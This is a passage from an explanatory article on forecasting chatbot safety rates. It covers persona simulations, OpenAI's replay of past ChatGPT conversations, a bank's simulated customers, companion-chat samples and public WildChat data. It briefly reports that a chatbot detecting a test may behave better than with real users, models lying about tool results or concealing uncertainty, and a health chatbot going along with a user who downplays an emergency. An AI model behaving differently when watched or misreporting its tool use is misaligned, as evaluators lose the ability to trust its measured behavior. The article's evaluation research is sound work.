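The sample sizes in Kim's study would be too small for evaluations where unsafe replies are rare. Fifty answers to a question that splits people evenly provide about as much information about the log-odds as 640 conversations with a 2% unsafe-reply rate. Fifty such conversations would be far too few to learn how age, distress and persona results relate to unsafe-reply rates among real users.

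The relation between persona rates and real rates also has to be the same in the missing group as in the observed ones, which isn't true in the running example. A model with an age effect and the persona rates as a covariate can estimate *g* only from cells C and D, the only two observed cells in the same age group. Among older users, distress multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by 5.2 for personas but only 3.1 for real people, so the model scales down the personas' distress effect. Among younger users it should be scaled up, because the odds ratio is 8.6 for personas and 13.5 for real people. The model therefore estimates 4.3% for cell B, where the true rate is 12%. This is better than the 3.1% from a model with only age and distress effects but worse than the personas' own 8%.

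Three observed cells are too few to learn such a pattern reliably, and a real test should have many more. But persona errors can differ between groups in real data too. In the party ratings that Tigre and Souto analyzed, the direction of the simulated respondents' error differed between party groups.

Kim's missing cells were also easier to fill than a company's are likely to be. Kim removed them deliberately, so the people in them had been as willing to answer as anyone else, and the sample still included people of the other sex in the same age band. A company may have no conversations from distressed users of any age, and those users may have refused to take part because of their distress.

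Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, simulated a loss of this kind with a survey of 946 Florida residents about Hurricane Milton. In a test set, they deleted the hurricane-preparation answers of people with at least two disadvantages, such as low income and a health problem, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill them in. Its typical error was 1.44 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.50 for the next-best method, and its average error was close to zero. But Wang and colleagues found that larger errors in opposite directions could cancel out to give a small average error, and that their language-model methods consistently gave vulnerable people answers that were too low. Claude had also seen complete answers from other vulnerable people, which a company with no conversations from the group wouldn't have.

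Finally, the persona results have to come from the same set-up throughout. In Kim and Cho's study, rewording a question about short videos raised the share of Gemini's personas who watched them from 32% to 77%. A correction learned on the 2024 survey also did poorly in 2025. Its error was 12.0 points for Gemini and 13.1 for EXAONE, compared with 6.7 for simply reusing the 2024 survey's results.

### A minimum test for these methods

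To test any claim that outside information improves survey estimates, Kim proposes using groups missing from the sample and a range of sample sizes. A test on observed groups at a single sample size can miss both main weaknesses shown in Kim's results. The fixed prior looks reasonable on observed groups because real answers from each group pull its estimates toward the truth. With only 50 respondents, bias correction looks as good as MRP, but it falls far behind as the sample grows.

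A company could run this test on groups that already have plenty of real conversations. It would hide one group at a time, estimate that group's unsafe-reply rate from samples of several sizes, and compare the estimates with the rate the reviewers found. The persona results should have to beat both MRP without personas and any previous test's results. The company should also hide several related groups at once, such as all distressed users, which Kim didn't try. Even then, a good result would apply only to groups that resemble the hidden ones. Kawano and colleagues say it is still an open question when evaluators can rely on estimates for a group with no real outcomes.

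## Testing on real conversations instead of personas

A company that already runs a chatbot has records of what people ask it. In a random sample of those records, different kinds of user appear in their real proportions and in their own words, so the company needs neither personas nor population shares. But the records contain only the old chatbot's replies, so they don't show how the next version will behave. OpenAI therefore replays old conversations with the new model.

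### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from past ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
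4. Have a judge model check the replies for each known kind of misbehavior. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The forecast is a rate per reply, so it isn't directly comparable with the running example's rates per user and per conversation.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content, reinforcing delusions and lying about tool use.

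Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to recognize, which matters because a chatbot that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to say whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost all conventional tests as tests.

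### How accurate the forecasts were

For the three earlier models, the researchers already had the real rates when they ran the simulation. GPT-5.4 was a stricter test because they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on April 20, when GPT-5.4 was in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the method look worse.

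Across all the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of difficult prompts that had drawn bad replies before, got seven right.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. That assumption gave a better forecast for nine of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. The simulation was better for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer doesn't know in advance which those will be.

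The table shows five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
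| Using web search as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very accurate. For the three mental-health categories, which are the closest to what SIM-VAIL tests, the old model's rate would have been a better guess than the forecast. Chance can't explain the threefold miss on emotional dependence, but it may explain the miss on delusions, where the forecast probably rests on only about six flagged replies.

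Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which let them separate two sources of error. Apart from chance, any gap between that result and the real rate must come from the test set-up, such as a search tool that works differently in the test. The difference between the results for GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's shows the effect of a change in the conversations, a kind of composition error. The set-up caused most of the largest errors, including the one for web search. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

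OpenAI is assessing its own models. It chose the categories, an OpenAI model did the judging, and nobody outside the company can check the private conversations. The public registration and the unfavorable comparison with GPT-5.2's rates make the results more credible, but they don't replace an independent check.

### What past conversations leave out

The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. If people save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, the forecast will miss those questions. In the running example, the true rate of 2.16% could come from a rate of 1.7% in the 80% of conversations the company can replay and 4% in the rest. Replaying would then give 1.7%, however many conversations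 the company used.

Another limit is that the new model writes only one reply, continuing a conversation in which the user was reacting to the old model. If a new model draws people into dependence over 20 messages, a single reply added to a more reserved model's conversation may show little of this. This might partly explain why the forecast for emotional dependence was so low, though the researchers didn't test it. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

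People may also bring new problems to a more capable model, and old logs won't include them. Nor can old logs show how teenagers will use a product that has so far been open only to adults. Usage also shifts without a new product. Misbehavior rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may account for some of that. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations.

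Measuring very rare harms takes huge samples. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a million replays. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is the same approach as oversampling distressed personas and then weighting.

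Privacy protection makes it harder to calculate rates for groups. OpenAI removed account-linked identifiers before the analysis, so an evaluator who sees only the remaining text can't look up a user's age or country. Guessing from the text is unreliable, as Sehgal and colleagues found when they tried to identify depressed users from their chats. A company might therefore know its overall rate but not how its chatbot treats distressed people under 30.

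### Simulated and real customers of one bank

Researchers can also use logs to check how realistic simulated users are. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated conversations with logged ones for a chatbot that handles card deliveries at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank. The simulator was Snowglobe, made by Guardrails AI, and each author works for Nubank or Guardrails AI.

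For each of four versions of the chatbot, they took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones. A judge model then applied five checks, such as whether the chatbot verified what the customer had told it. The table shows the average failure rate over the five checks. The basic simulator is a language model that plays customers from short descriptions, without Snowglobe's planning.

| Chatbot version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Basic simulator |
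|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions and swapped the middle two. The basic simulator ranked the best version last. Snowglobe's average failure rate across the four versions was 38.2%, close to the real 37.6%, but only because errors of up to 12 points canceled out. Four versions are also too few to show that Snowglobe ranks versions accurately in general.

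As in the laboratory comparisons of real and simulated users, the simulated customers wrote far more than real ones, typically 111 words per conversation compared with 19. Seven of the bank's experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations, and correctly identified 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones.

Nubank then used simulation to develop the chatbot's successor. In a live trial, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old chatbot, and satisfaction rose sharply. Later the team simulated over 16,000 conversations to compare cheaper models, and the one it picked raised that share by another 8.8 points. These improvements are real, but they don't show that simulation identified the better candidates, because the rejected ones were never tested with customers. A proper test of the screening would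 also release a few rejected candidates.

### A weighted sample of companion chats

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, started from about 35,000 real Chinese-language conversations with a companion chatbot. They narrowed these to 18,383, with at most one per person, and grouped them by the chatbot's performance: good (about 650), mixed (about 15,500) and poor (about 2,230). They then drew 333 conversations from each group.

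Only 3.6% of the 18,383 conversations are good. Estimates for the full set therefore use a weight of 1.96 for each good conversation in the sample, 46.55 for each mixed one and 6.70 for each poor one. Without the weights, a third of the conversations would appear to be poor, when the true figure is 12%. Weighting reduces the effective sample size from 999 to about 458.

Before sampling, the researchers removed all acute-crisis conversations and those in which the user had little personal information to reveal. Weighting can't restore these conversations, so a safety tester who used this sample would have no data on the users most at risk.

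The study also shows why real conversations alone may not be enough to build a realistic simulated user. Liu and colleagues wanted a simulator that reveals painful matters only after the chatbot has earned its trust, for example by accurately describing how the user feels. They trained versions on different data and had each talk to a considerate chatbot and an insensitive one. The share of personas who revealed more than surface facts was 61 percentage points higher with the considerate chatbot when the simulator had been trained on invented conversations, but only 8 points higher when it had been trained on real conversations alone.

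A likely reason is that the real chatbot was rarely considerate. It performed well in only 2.28% of rated conversations, and in only one of 868 acute-crisis conversations, so the logs contained little evidence of how people respond to a good chatbot. The researchers filled that gap with invented conversations based on their own theory, which the real data only partly support. Real users tended to open up after the chatbot had earned their trust, but how often it did so didn't reliably predict how much they finally revealed.

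Even the simulator that Liu and colleagues preferred for Chinese was distinguishable from real users. When raters chose between its next message and the real user's, they mistook the simulator's for the real one 38% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. All five raters belonged to the project team.

### Combining logs with personas

Logs are better for measuring how common each kind of conversation is and how the chatbot handles the common ones. Personas are more useful for situations that are rare or haven't happened yet. OpenAI uses both approaches. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts from replaying OpenAI employees' work with a coding agent, as well as mental-health tests with adversarial simulated users.

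Suppose the company in the running example plans to open its chatbot to teenagers and expects them to account for 10% of conversations. Replaying its logs gives an unsafe-reply rate of 2.16% for existing users, and teenage personas give 5%. The combined forecast is

(0.9 × 2.16%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 2.44%.

If the personas are better behaved than real teenagers and the real rate for teenagers is 10%, the overall rate will be 2.94%. The company can publish both figures. Most of the forecast comes from real conversations, so even a large error in the personas has a limited effect on the overall rate. The rate for teenagers is as uncertain as before.

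Rare situations need a different calculation. Suppose that in 50 of a million logged conversations, a user in a manic state wants to stop taking lithium. The company could replay all 50, but it would get only one new reply from each. It could also write personas based on those 50 conversations and use them to simulate 500 complete conversations. If the chatbot gives an unsafe reply in 20% of the simulations, the estimated rate is 50 in a million times 20%, or 10 in a million conversations. The company can also use replays to check the personas. If the chatbot's first reply is unsafe far more often with real messages than with simulated ones, the personas are unrealistic.

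The estimate also depends on finding the relevant conversations. If the classifier that searches the logs finds only half of them, and the ones it misses are similar to the ones it finds, the true rate is 20 in a million.

This approach works best when the cells describe what happens in a conversation, such as its topic or whether the user repeats a refused request. The company can count these events and topics in its logs even after removing everything that identifies the user. For age or income, the company would need another source.

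Personas drawn from conversation logs still need weights. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) built 500 personas from real conversations on an app, but those conversations came disproportionately from young women and often concerned their partners, so it balanced the personas across 17 kinds of situation, from grief to idle chat. Weighting the results for each situation by its share of the original conversations would bring the average closer to a rate for that app.

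Logs can also make personas for emergencies more realistic. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested health chatbots in India, Kenya and South Africa. Local staff read samples of past chats so that the personas would write as real users do, including the mix of Hindi and English common in India. The study then put these personas in dangerous situations. The chatbots treated the situations as emergencies at first, but often stopped doing so when the user played down the danger. When one user thought her baby was moving less at 32 weeks of pregnancy because babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that this "can be normal". A random sample of chats about diet and exercise might contain no such case.

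### What outsiders can do without logs

Researchers outside OpenAI can replay public conversations instead. The best-known collection is WildChat, a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with three GPT-5 models to forecast rates of unwanted behavior, then compared the forecasts with the real rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent logs. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

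Some errors were much larger than that average. A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports that 95% of WildChat forecasts for five OpenAI models were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies could mean a real rate of anywhere from about 1 to 110. Errors were far larger for misbehavior involving tools and long tasks, which hardly appear in WildChat. About two-thirds of the replayed conversations had at most two user messages, so WildChat is also a poor source of data on harms that build up slowly.

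Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge model made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average, but much worse for detecting when a model conceals its uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked those 11 almost identically. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model. They could check WildChat forecasts against real rates only for OpenAI's models, so an outsider testing another company's chatbot has more reason to trust the ranking than the rates.

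The OpenAI researchers used a random sample of WildChat without reweighting it. An outsider could weight the conversations by topic to match OpenAI's published figures on what people use ChatGPT for, and add personas for the tasks WildChat lacks. This might reduce the error from using conversations that are two or three years old.
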